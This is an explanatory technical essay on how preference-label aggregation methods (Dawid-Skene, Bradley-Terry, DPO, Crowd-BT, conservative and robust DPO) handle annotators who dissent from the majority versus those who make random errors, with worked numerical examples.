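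The assumption that the inferred labels match the majority's view needs checking, because a contested pair labelled by only three people will sometimes have two minority annotators. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators label each pair in a large dataset, and the estimation starts from majority votes. The first maximisation step gives majority annotators a reliability of 94% and minority annotators 80%, so their votes have weights of 2.80 and 1.37. On a contested pair with two minority annotators and one majority annotator, the single vote outweighs the other two by 2.80 to 2.74. The inferred labels therefore move towards the majority's view, which widens the small initial difference in agreement. The minority annotators' estimated reliability falls to 74% in the next round and settles at about 71%, close to the 68% in the simplified calculation.

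Dawid-Skene estimation rates dissenters as less reliable only when the same people dissent each time. If a different fifth of the annotators dissented on each contested pair, the amount of dissent would be the same, but everyone would agree with the majority about 90% of the time. All the weights would then be equal, and Dawid-Skene estimation would give the same results as majority voting.

### The mirror image

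In the one-coin model, swapping every inferred label for its opposite and replacing every annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the likelihood unchanged. An annotator with a 95% chance of matching the original labels has a 5% chance of matching the swapped ones, so both solutions fit the data equally well.

The mirror image is easiest to interpret when every pair is contested. The usual solution has majority annotators right 95% of the time and minority annotators right 5% of the time. In the mirror image the minority is right 95% of the time and the majority 5%. No quantity of labels can favour one over the other. (When only some pairs are contested, the exact mirror image is less attractive, since it also reverses the answers on which everyone agreed.)

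Statisticians choose between the two solutions by assuming that annotators do better than chance. Gao and Zhou keep the solution in which average reliability is above 50%. Shah and Zhou list this as one of three common restrictions. Another requires every annotator to be right at least half the time, and the third requires this of only one designated annotator. Pullin and colleagues build a milder version into their software. Their starting assumption is that each annotator is right about 60% of the time, and it carries roughly as much weight as eight earlier observations.

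It is sensible to assume that annotators are better than chance on average when they are identifying birds, but with contested preferences this assumption just favours the larger group. In the fully contested dataset, average reliability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% in the usual solution and 23% in the mirror image, only because the majority is larger.

The choice of restriction also affects how the method treats dissenters. If only the annotators' average accuracy has to exceed 50%, an annotator who dissents on most pairs gets a negative weight, which reverses their votes. If every annotator's accuracy has to be at least 50%, the lowest possible weight is zero, so the method ignores the dissenter's votes. The prior in Pullin and colleagues' software does little to raise the estimate for someone who has labelled many pairs. With eight imaginary observations at 60% accuracy and 100 real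 ones at 5%, the estimate is only about 9%.

The better-than-chance assumption does not exclude a second solution, in which the minority is right on the contested pairs and everyone is usually right on the others. In the dataset with 30% contested pairs, this solution gives minority annotators a reliability of 95% and majority annotators 68%, so both groups beat chance. When each pair has many labels, maximum likelihood estimation rejects this solution because it requires four fifths of the annotators to be wrong on contested pairs, whereas the usual solution requires only one fifth. An annotator's estimated reliability is therefore relative to a particular pool. If a developer recruited a new pool with the proportions reversed, the two groups would swap ratings without anyone changing their mind or becoming more careful.

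### The assumption of independent mistakes

The likelihood multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent given the correct label. Once that label is fixed, one annotator's mistake on an item must not make another's more or less likely. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, identify this as the key assumption of the Dawid-Skene model. They call it debatable but note that the model has been very useful in practice.

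Annotators who share a value violate the independence assumption. In the example, two minority annotators each depart from the inferred label on 32% of pairs. If they did so independently, they would both depart from it on about 10% of pairs. The actual figure is 27%, because their shared value leads them to object to the same labels. An analyst with enough labels from the same people could detect this excess, but the model has no parameter for it and treats their shared view as coincidence.

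This also makes the method's probabilities far too extreme. Suppose four majority annotators choose P and one minority annotator chooses Q. The log-odds are 4 × 2.94 − 0.75, or about 11, so the odds in favour of P are roughly 61,000 to 1. A developer who looked for contested pairs by searching for inferred labels with middling probabilities would miss this one. The plain vote share of 80% is more informative about the disagreement.

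Walter and Irwig analyse a medical case with the same ambiguity. Three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. Reader 2 alone reported it in 59 men, reader 1 alone in 23, and reader 3 alone in 21. The fitted model gave reader 2 the highest error rates. It estimated that he missed 36% of true cases, against 24% and 25% for the others, and raised a false alarm on 3.5% of men without thickening, against about 1%.

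Walter and Irwig say that reader 2 may have been less accurate, or may have used a different diagnostic strategy despite efforts to standardise the readers' definitions. They add that the results would also fit correlated errors by readers 1 and 3. If those two shared a mistaken habit, their agreement would make reader 2 appear less accurate.

With three readers, the model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each reader and the share of men who have the condition. Three yes-or-no readings can form eight patterns, but because the total number of men is known, the counts supply only seven independent numbers. These are enough to estimate the unknowns but leave none to test the independence assumption. A fourth reader would give 15 independent numbers for nine unknowns.

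### Where the method beats majority voting, and where it loses

Dawid-Skene estimation usually improves on majority voting when items do have correct labels and annotators vary in skill. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the error rates of the two methods on five sets of labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

| Dataset | Errors with majority voting | Errors with Dawid-Skene estimation |
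|---|---|---|
| TREC | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Bluebird | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| RTE | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Web | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| Dog | 17.9% | 15.9% |

The improvement is large on Bluebird and Web and modest on Dog. Gao and Zhou explain where such gains can come from with an extreme example, a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. If 100 people in a crowd of 10,000 are experts, majority voting is wrong about 16% of the time. With far fewer experts, majority voting does little better than tossing a coin, because chance variation in the guesses outweighs the experts' votes. Dawid-Skene estimation can still identify the experts because they agree with each other much more often than guessers do. Their estimated reliability rises, while that of the guessers falls to 50%, which gives their votes no weight. Gao and Zhou prove that the method's error rate shrinks exponentially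 as the number of experts grows.

The experts in this example are a tiny minority, yet the method gives them the highest ratings. Dissenters get low ratings when the people who outnumber them also agree with each other. In the 30% example, suppose the majority annotators were more careless and slipped on 30% of pairs, while minority annotators still slipped on 5%. If each pair had many labels, the best-fitting solution would then take the minority's view as correct on the contested pairs and treat the majority's view as error, which is no fairer.

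Gao and Zhou also describe a case in which the method does worse than majority voting, and it is the one that most resembles preference data. It has two types of item and two equally large groups of annotators. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own type and guesses on the other. The rarer type makes up about √m of the m items.

Suppose 100 annotators each label the same 10,000 items, 100 of which are rare. Fifty annotators specialise in common items and guess on the rare ones, while the other fifty specialise in rare items and guess on the common ones. The common-item specialists have an overall reliability of about 80% and a weight of 1.37. The rare-item specialists are guessing 99% of the time, so their reliability is 50.3% and their weight is about 0.01. The method applies these weights to every item, so on the rare ones it relies almost entirely on the annotators who are guessing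 and gets nearly half of the labels wrong. Majority voting gets almost all of them right, because the guesses roughly cancel out and the rare-item specialists' votes decide the result.

The failure in this example comes from using one number to describe an annotator across different kinds of item. It has nothing to do with values, since every item has a correct label. The minority annotators' weight was wrong on uncontested pairs for the same reason. A preference dataset that mixes medical advice, code and poetry probably contains such specialists. Gao and Zhou suggest adding a hidden type for each annotator, but leave open whether this method would have any guarantee.

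Sparse data can also cause problems for Dawid-Skene estimation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested it with machine classifiers as annotators, each labelling a random half of the items. When started from the majority vote, Dawid-Skene got between 48% and 75% of the labels wrong on three datasets, while majority voting got between 1% and 16% wrong. The starting point caused the failure. With a better one, Dawid-Skene did about as well as majority voting or slightly better on two of the datasets, and came within a tenth of a percentage point of it on the third. But annotators of preference data often see only a small fraction of the pairs, and a developer who applies the method to such data without checking the result could make the labels considerably worse.

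### Screening by agreement

Many developers never fit a Dawid-Skene model to their preference data, but some apply a similar rule by hand. OpenAI's hiring test for InstructGPT contractors, for example, also estimated a person's reliability from their agreement with a reference answer. The reference was the researchers' judgement instead of an inferred label, and people who failed were excluded instead of being given less weight.

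Suppose such a test has 50 pairs, 15 of them contested, with a pass mark of 40, and the researchers side with the majority. A majority annotator who slips 5% of the time averages 47.5. An equally careful annotator who holds the minority view on the contested pairs averages 34. To reach 40, the minority annotator would have to slip on at least five of the contested pairs, so being careless on those pairs makes them more likely to be hired.

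Screening is useful for excluding people who click at random, who would score about 25. The developer could still exclude them by scoring candidates only on the 35 uncontested pairs, where the careful minority annotator gets 95% like everyone else. But it is hard to know which pairs are uncontested. Questions with checkable answers are the safest choice, although a candidate who does well on them might still be careless about tone.

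After Dawid-Skene estimation, a researcher can still go back to the original labels and look for a pattern in the low-rated annotators' choices. A company that screens annotators with a hiring test cannot check which views it has excluded in this way, because the people who failed left no labels in the dataset. Agreement among the remaining contractors will look high, but it will be little evidence of how much people outside the company disagree.

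NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer3-Preference drops individual labels instead, keeping only the three closest scores on each pair. Suppose five annotators score a pair from the split world, and scores on the same side always lie closer together than scores on opposite sides. The three scores kept then all come from the majority side. Individual annotators choose Q 23% of the time, but the final label favours Q only about 8% of the time, and whenever it favours P, it leaves out any scores for Q.

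Treating outliers separately on each pair is gentler than Dawid-Skene estimation in one respect. A person whose score is an outlier on one pair still has a full vote on the next, so two careful minority annotators can outvote one majority annotator's misclick on a question of fact. Dawid-Skene estimation would be the better choice if some annotators were guessing, because it would give their votes less weight on every pair. Which procedure does less damage depends on whether the people who keep disagreeing are careless or have different preferences, and neither procedure distinguishes between these cases.

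## What does the Bradley-Terry model do with a minority's comparisons?

Dawid-Skene estimation reduces a dissenter's influence by rating annotators. The Bradley-Terry model does not rate them at all. Statisticians developed it to rank competitors in sports, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) recounts, and it has one score for each competitor. In preference data the competitors are responses, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

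P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The Bradley-Terry model gives a dissenter's label the same weight as any other, so each dissenting label narrows the reward gap between the two responses. Even if the remaining gap is small, the next stage of training can make the language model produce the majority's preferred response almost every time.

### Two readings of the formula

The formula gives a probability but doesn't specify the source of the randomness. One person could be inconsistent, picking P 77% of the time and Q the rest. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) adopt this reading, which psychologists call the Luce choice rule, in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit probability for each response and chooses between two in proportion to those probabilities. Someone who gives one response 0.4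 and another 0.1 would pick the first 80% of the time. They prove that if annotators behave this way, a reward model with unlimited data recovers the implicit probabilities.

The randomness could also come from differences between people. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the same formula for annotators whose choices are consistent. Each response has a true score r, each annotator adds a personal bias to each score, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) across annotators, the share of people who prefer A is σ(r(A) − r(B)). They note that fixing the scores and making each comparison random gives the same formula.

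The population reading still assumes a true score and treats each person's departure from it as a bias, although it seems more favourable to dissenters because it allows that 23% of people really do prefer Q. It also assumes that the differences in bias come independently from the same bell curve for every pair. In the split world, opinions form two clusters instead of one hump, and someone who wants a blunt reply to one prompt will probably want one to the next.

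### Dissent as a smaller reward gap

As in DPO, each label pulls on the reward gap with a force equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. With 770 labels for P and 230 for Q, the two sides balance when the model predicts 77% for P, because 770 × 0.23 = 230 × 0.77. The fitted gap is then

log(0.77/0.23) = 1.21.

If everyone shared the majority's view and slipped 5% of the time, the gap would be log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dissent lowers it to 1.21, and so do the extra slips in the noise world.

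Each annotator in the split world picks their own favourite 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.94 in one direction or the other, so no individual has a gap of 1.21.

A real reward model is seldom trained on 1,000 labels for one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on the answers of competing language models. The site had 130 models, each compared more than 26,000 times on average. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to rely on features that responses share, such as warmth. It could still learn a gap of about 1.21 from thousands of different pairs of warm and blunt replies, but a dissenter's label on one prompt would then also change the scores of replies to other prompts.

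### From a small gap to a near-certainty

DPO starts from a formula for the best attainable model. Under this formula, the ratio of P's probability to Q's in the trained model is the starting model's ratio multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to write P and Q, and that these are the only two replies.

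| β | Ratio of P to Q | Share of replies that are Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 420 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 177,000 to 1 | 0.0006% |

At β = 1 the language model reproduces the annotators' 77:23 split. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 12.1, and the blunt reply practically disappears. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this "preference collapse". They point out that with no penalty, a 51% majority makes the model give the majority's response every time. The collapse doesn't depend on any flaw in the reward model, which in this example has learned the vote share perfectly.

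In the noise world, a developer should want collapse. Everyone there prefers P, so a model with β = 1 would send 23% of users a reply that nobody prefers, just because tired annotators made slips. A low β removes the effect of those slips, much as a majority vote does.

Even in the split world, keeping the 77:23 ratio does not serve users better if the model can't tell which users want which reply. Suppose 80% of users want P and 20% want Q. Always sending P gives 80% of users the reply they want, while sending P at random 77% of the time and Q otherwise does so for only 0.8 × 0.77 + 0.2 × 0.23 ≈ 66%.

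The proportions matter more when someone wants to know what people think. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain may decide differently depending on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, but a model that always outputs the majority's choice doesn't show how large the minority is.

The starting model can distort the proportions too. If it writes the blunt reply, Q, nine times as often as the warm one, then at β = 1 the trained model still writes Q 73% of the time, even though only 23% of labels favoured it. Xiao and colleagues found that such lopsided starting points are common. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, one response usually had nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because a longer text's probability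 is a product of more terms and so tends to be lower.

A different proposed penalty makes the language model match the reward model's proportions. The first version sometimes produced gibberish because it also gave probability to meaningless text. The second version applies the matching only to responses that are plausible under the starting model. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on the smaller OPT-1.3B. This corrects the optimisation step, but it preserves slips and dissent equally, because the reward gap is 1.21 in either case.

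Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge a legitimate use for β. Reward models often overfit their training labels, so the differences between their rewards can be the wrong size, and β can rescale them. A developer who picks β by trial and error may be correcting the reward model, suppressing a minority, or both.

### Why two groups don't add up to one Bradley-Terry model

With only two responses, some reward gap always reproduces the vote share exactly. With three or more, the gap between the first and third responses must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third.

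Two groups that each satisfy this constraint can break it when their labels are pooled. Suppose there is a third reply, M, which is friendly but short. The majority (80% of annotators) gives scores of 4 to P, 2 to M and 0 to Q, while the minority gives 0 to P, 2 to M and 4 to Q. Each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. The next table compares the pooled vote shares with the best fit of a single Bradley-Terry model, assuming every pair appears equally often.

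| Comparison | Actual share for the first reply | Share predicted by a single model |
|---|---|---|
| P against M | 73% | 69% |
| M against Q | 73% | 69% |
| P against Q | 79% | 83% |

A share of 73% corresponds to a score gap of 0.99. Two such gaps add up to 1.97, so the first two results imply that P should beat Q 88% of the time. The actual figure is 79%, because a fifth of annotators prefer Q however far apart the replies are. The single model, fitted to all three shares, gets each of them wrong. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry groups have no single Bradley-Terry equivalent.

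Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the compromise with a simulation of two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model fitted to their pooled choices produces lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

They repeated the experiment with text, using two language models as the annotators, one that writes short sentences and one that writes long ones. A third model, trained on a mixture of their choices, produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of them did. In a second version, a single artificial annotator who liked short and long sentences but not medium ones made all the choices. Training then worked properly, and the model wrote both short and long sentences. One annotator with two favourites can therefore lead to a different result from two annotators with one favourite each, although the Bradley-Terry formula is the same in both cases.

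Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) offer evidence from human labels in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or mood. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

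The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 4% of these prompts, compared with 52% for the model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25% for the model trained on all the labels. The model trained on all the labels was also worse than the helpfulness model at predicting which response annotators found more helpful (68% against 73%). The labels conflicted because the annotators were following different instructions, not because a minority dissented, but a reward model gets no information about why two groups of labels conflict.

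### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that when the groups are pooled, the reward model's scores rank responses by how often each one wins on average against the others. They assume unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

At the best fit, the pulls on each response's score described earlier cancel out, so its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. In the table above, P's predicted shares are 69% and 83%, and its actual shares are 73% and 79%; both pairs average 76%. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

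This is Borda's rule in another form. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO behaves the same way. Relative to the starting model, it most increases the probability of the responses with the highest average win rates.

Borda's rule is a respectable voting method, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can pass over an option that would beat every other option head-to-head. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it rewards tactical voting. An annotator who wants Q to win and sees P as its main rival could help Q by voting against P, even when P is paired with an option they like less. The annotator would be deliberately misreporting their preference, so the label would be neither an accidental error nor genuine dissent.

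The comparison with elections is imperfect because there is no fixed list of candidates. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that the model also changes while developers collect the data.

### A summary that no group strongly favours

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the result with three equally large groups who judge summaries of different lengths. Group A strongly prefers long summaries, group B strongly prefers short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium ones. The last row gives each summary's average win rate against the other two.

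| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium has the lowest average score but the highest win rate. For example, groups A and C each choose medium over short 73% of the time and group B does so 5% of the time, which averages 50.3%. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

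The effect is very small in this example. The fitted gap between medium and either other length is 0.013, so at β = 1 the language model would write each length about a third of the time. At β = 0.1 it would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. It would write medium summaries every time only if the developer maximised the reward alone.

Choosing medium is also more defensible than the word "mediocrity" suggests, because two of the three groups would vote for it over either short or long. The objection to it is based on how strong the preferences are. Group A or B would gain three units if its favourite were chosen instead, while the other two groups would lose one unit each.

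### Strong feelings in a small group

Strength of preference matters more in another of Shirali and colleagues' examples. Nine tenths of annotators slightly prefer response 2 to response 1, scoring them 1 and 0.5 respectively. The remaining tenth find response 2 offensive and score it −10, while also scoring response 1 at 0.5. The average scores are −0.1 for response 2 and 0.5 for response 1, so a developer who cared about average welfare would choose response 1.

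Response 2 nevertheless wins 56% of the comparisons. The majority only slightly prefers response 2, picking it 62% of the time, but it supplies 90% of the labels. The offended group already picks response 1 practically every time, so its labels would be the same if its score for response 2 were −1,000 instead of −10. At β = 0.1, the trained model would give response 2 about 92% of the time, again assuming a neutral starting model.

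Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more familiar case, also hypothetical. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to university and asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who needed the information. Those students made no mistakes in their labels, and their labels had full weight in training the reward model.

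They do not conclude that strong preferences should always win. They point out that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that mutes extremes offers some protection against that.

They also prove that pooling is sometimes harmless. A reward model ranks responses by their average value to people if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every response. Slips and passing moods may roughly meet this condition. Dissent over values usually doesn't, because it concentrates on particular responses. For example, most people have no strong feelings about a paragraph on Pell Grants, but a few care a great deal. Both Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues prove that developers cannot in general recover the ranking by average value from anonymous labels alone.

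Shirali and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a reward model loses by ignoring groups, using a partly artificial test. They relabelled HH-RLHF as if three equally large groups had judged it, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. An ordinary reward model agreed with the groups' average preference on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three groups agreed on raised this to 93.9%. The loss from pooling was noticeable but modest, at least when the groups disagreed only about length.

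### The choice of rivals affects the winner

A win rate depends on the opposition. Shirali and colleagues show how much this can matter with two equally large groups and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Responses 1 and 2 are almost tied when people compare them directly, with response 2 just ahead. Response 3 is neither group's favourite, but response 1 beats it 57% of the time and response 2 only 52% of the time. Extra comparisons with response 3 therefore raise response 1's score relative to response 2's. Response 2 scores higher when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but response 1 scores higher when it makes up 4%, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove this effect.

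To see how often this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer was sampled could alter the ranking, and for 136 (9%) it could change the winner. The respondents answered survey questions instead of comparing pairs, so these figures depend on the researchers' model of how people choose.

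When a developer samples responses from the current language model, annotators compare each reply with others from that model. If many of those ramble, a blunt reply may win often and get a good score. After an update makes the model's replies shorter and clearer, the same blunt reply may score worse with the same annotators.

### A reliability for each annotator

Plain Bradley-Terry fitting has an obvious weakness, which is that it trusts careless annotators as much as careful ones. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, wanted to recover a "gold-standard" ranking of items such as documents from online workers of varying quality. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator k a number η between 0 and 1:

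P(annotator k prefers A to B) = η × σ(gap) + (1 − η) × σ(−gap).

*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes this as a combination of Dawid-Skene and Bradley-Terry. An annotator with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, so even a fully reliable annotator sometimes picks the lower-scoring response. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% whatever the gap between the scores, and the annotator's labels have no influence on the scores. At η = 0 only the second term remains, and the annotator tends to pick the lower-scoring response.

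If every pair in a dataset is contested in the same way as P and Q, then of every 1,000 labels, majority annotators give 760 for P and 40 for Q, and minority annotators give 10 for P and 190 for Q. Crowd-BT can fit these labels with an η of 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. It counts the minority's labels in reverse, which produces 950 labels for P and 50 for Q. The fitted gap is 2.94, the same as if every annotator had belonged to the majority.

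This is worse for dissenters than plain Bradley-Terry fitting, which gives a gap of 1.21. With β = 1, the share of blunt replies falls from 23% to 5%. With β = 0.1, the ratio of warm replies to blunt ones rises from 177,000 to 1 to about six trillion to 1. The dissenters' preference would have had more influence if they had given no labels and the developer had fitted plain Bradley-Terry to majority labels containing a few more slips.

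The model would fit the labels equally well if every score were reversed and each η replaced with 1 − η, as in the one-coin Dawid-Skene model. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes a safeguard that Chen and colleagues added for sparse data, an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, as judged by a perfect annotator. This keeps the scores from becoming extreme but doesn't settle which group is right, because one win and one loss fit the reversed scores equally well.

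### A scale for each annotator

Another approach keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but multiplies the gap by a separate scale γ for each annotator, who then prefers A with probability σ(γ × gap). *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses a method of this kind. An annotator with a large γ nearly always picks the higher-scoring response, while one with a γ near zero picks almost at random and has little influence on the scores.

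If γ cannot be negative, the lowest possible value is zero, and a person who always dissents gets exactly that. The model then treats them as indifferent between every pair of responses. But this annotator picks Q in 95 cases out of 100, which nobody would do by tossing a coin. (If γ can be negative, the model reverses the dissenter's labels, as Crowd-BT does.)

| Method | What the 190 considered labels for Q do | Fitted gap |
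|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Count in full for Q | 1.21 |
| Scale γ, zero or above | Have no effect | 2.94 |
| Crowd-BT | Count for P | 2.94 |

The difference is smaller when people agree on most questions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of pairs are contested and a minority annotator sides with the majority's view on 68% of all pairs. If the gap is 2.94 on every pair, Crowd-BT gives this annotator an η of 0.7, and the scale method gives a γ of 0.26. A model with γ = 0.26 assumes that the annotator has the majority's preferences at about a quarter of the strength. The annotator actually shares those preferences at full strength on 70% of pairs and has equally strong opposite preferences on the rest.

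*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* reports that plain Bradley-Terry fitting performs badly when workers vary in reliability, so both methods have sensible uses. Crowd-BT can recover the labels of someone who misunderstood which button means "better", while a non-negative scale can only discard them. If a developer suspects dissent but must choose between the two, the scale would do less harm, because losing 190 honest labels is better than counting them for the other side.

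## How do robust preference losses discount dissenting labels?

Unlike Crowd-BT, most robust preference losses don't require a record of which annotator gave each label, so developers can use them on anonymous preference data. These losses keep DPO's reward gap but change how strongly each label affects it.

*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to want robust losses. It cites a finding that raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points can cut a model's win rate (how often a judge prefers its replies to a competitor's) by 30 points. Some robust losses assume that the same fraction of labels is wrong throughout the dataset. Others use the model during training to identify which labels look wrong.

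### A fixed flip rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses two losses that use a fixed flip rate, e. Both losses assume that annotators' true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that each label is then flipped at random with probability e, which is below a half and the same for every annotator and pair.

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed the older loss, conservative DPO (cDPO), in 2023. It hedges on every label. If the gap is the recorded winner's reward minus the recorded loser's, then

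cDPO loss = −(1 − e) log σ(gap) − e log σ(−gap).

With e = 0.2, conservative DPO counts each label as 0.8 of a label for the chosen reply and 0.2 of a label for the other. The 770 labels for the warm reply P and 230 for the blunt reply Q therefore become 616 + 46 = 662 for P and 154 + 184 = 338 for Q. The best fit gives P a 66.2% chance, and the gap is log(0.662/0.338) = 0.67. Conservative DPO therefore gives the minority more influence than plain DPO, whose gap is 1.21.

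Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO moves the fit the wrong way. If chance really had reversed a fifth of the labels, the true preference would be stronger than the recorded 77%, not weaker. Their own loss, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the second term where cDPO adds it, and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = [−(1 − e) log σ(gap) + e log σ(−gap)] / (1 − 2e).

Each label for P now counts as 1.33 labels for P and minus 0.33 of a label for Q, and the reverse holds for each label for Q. The 770 labels for P become 1,027 for P and −257 for Q, and the 230 labels for Q become 307 for Q and −77 for P. The totals are 950 for P and 50 for Q, so rDPO fits a 95% preference for P, with a gap of 2.94. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that if the flips are random and e is correct, the expected rDPO loss equals the plain DPO loss on the labels before the flips.

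In the split world, 95% is the rate at which majority annotators choose P, so rDPO has removed the minority completely. This happens because minority annotators choose Q 95% of the time, so their labels look exactly like reversed majority labels. The totals are the same whether a fifth of the annotators hold the opposite preference or 20% of labels are flipped.

The next table shows what each loss does to the language model, again assuming that it starts out equally likely to write P and Q.

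| Loss (e = 0.2) | Fitted share for P | Gap | Share of replies that are Q at β = 1 | Ratio of P to Q at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 66.2% | 0.67 | 34% | 830 to 1 |
| Plain DPO | 77% | 1.21 | 23% | 177,000 to 1 |
| rDPO | 95% | 2.94 | 5% | 6 trillion to 1 |

rDPO strengthens every label, including those for Q. Chowdhury and colleagues show that cDPO subtracts e from a label's pull under plain DPO (the model's probability for the opposite choice), while rDPO adds e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.33 when e is 0.2. If the model currently gives P a 77% chance, rDPO raises the pull of a label for Q from 0.77 to 1.10 and that of a label for P from 0.23 to 0.56. But there are 770 labels for P and only 230 for Q, so adding the same amount to every label helps P more.

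### Where does the flip rate come from?

rDPO's effect on dissent depends almost entirely on e. With unlimited labels, the fitted share for P is (0.77 − e)/(1 − 2e).

| Assumed flip rate e | Fitted share for P | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 5% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 84% | 1.64 |
| 20% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 23% | 100% | No limit |

The 5% row is correct for the split world, where everyone slips on 5% of pairs, and the 23% row is correct for the noise world, where everyone prefers P. In the split world, rDPO with the 5% rate removes the slips and recovers the 80% share of annotators who prefer P. The loss can therefore preserve dissent if the developer knows how often people slip, but the developer can't work out from the formula which row to use.

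If the assumed error rate is above 23%, the corrected count for Q is negative and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap widens until training ends. A modest overestimate of the rate can have the same effect on pairs with little disagreement. If 95% of labels favour one response, for example, any assumed rate of 5% or more makes the best-fitting gap infinite.

Chowdhury and colleagues treat e as known in their proofs, but in practice they propose choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking the results on labels kept out of training. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy.

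That doesn't show that 10% of the labels were errors. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs on which the model ranks the recorded winner higher. On the P and Q pair, a model that ranks P higher scores 77% whether its gap is 0.67 or 2.94, so accuracy is the same for every value of e in the table. In a real network, accuracy does vary with e, because e affects how the network generalises to new prompts. Cross-validation can therefore find a useful value of e without finding the annotators' error rate.

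Flips also increase the number of labels needed for learning. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as plain DPO needs on clean data, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Using agreement scores to set the flip rate

A developer could estimate e from how often annotators agree, instead of guessing it. *When Annotators Disagree*, by Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, proposes such a method for classification. In its worked example, three radiologists label chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy.

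The method uses Cohen's kappa, a score that corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50% and the error rate is

e = (1 − √κ)/2.

Two annotators drawn at random agree on P and Q about 64.6% of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.29 and an error rate of 23%, which equals the minority's share of the labels. A developer who used this rate in rDPO would fit a 100% preference for P in both the split world and the noise world.

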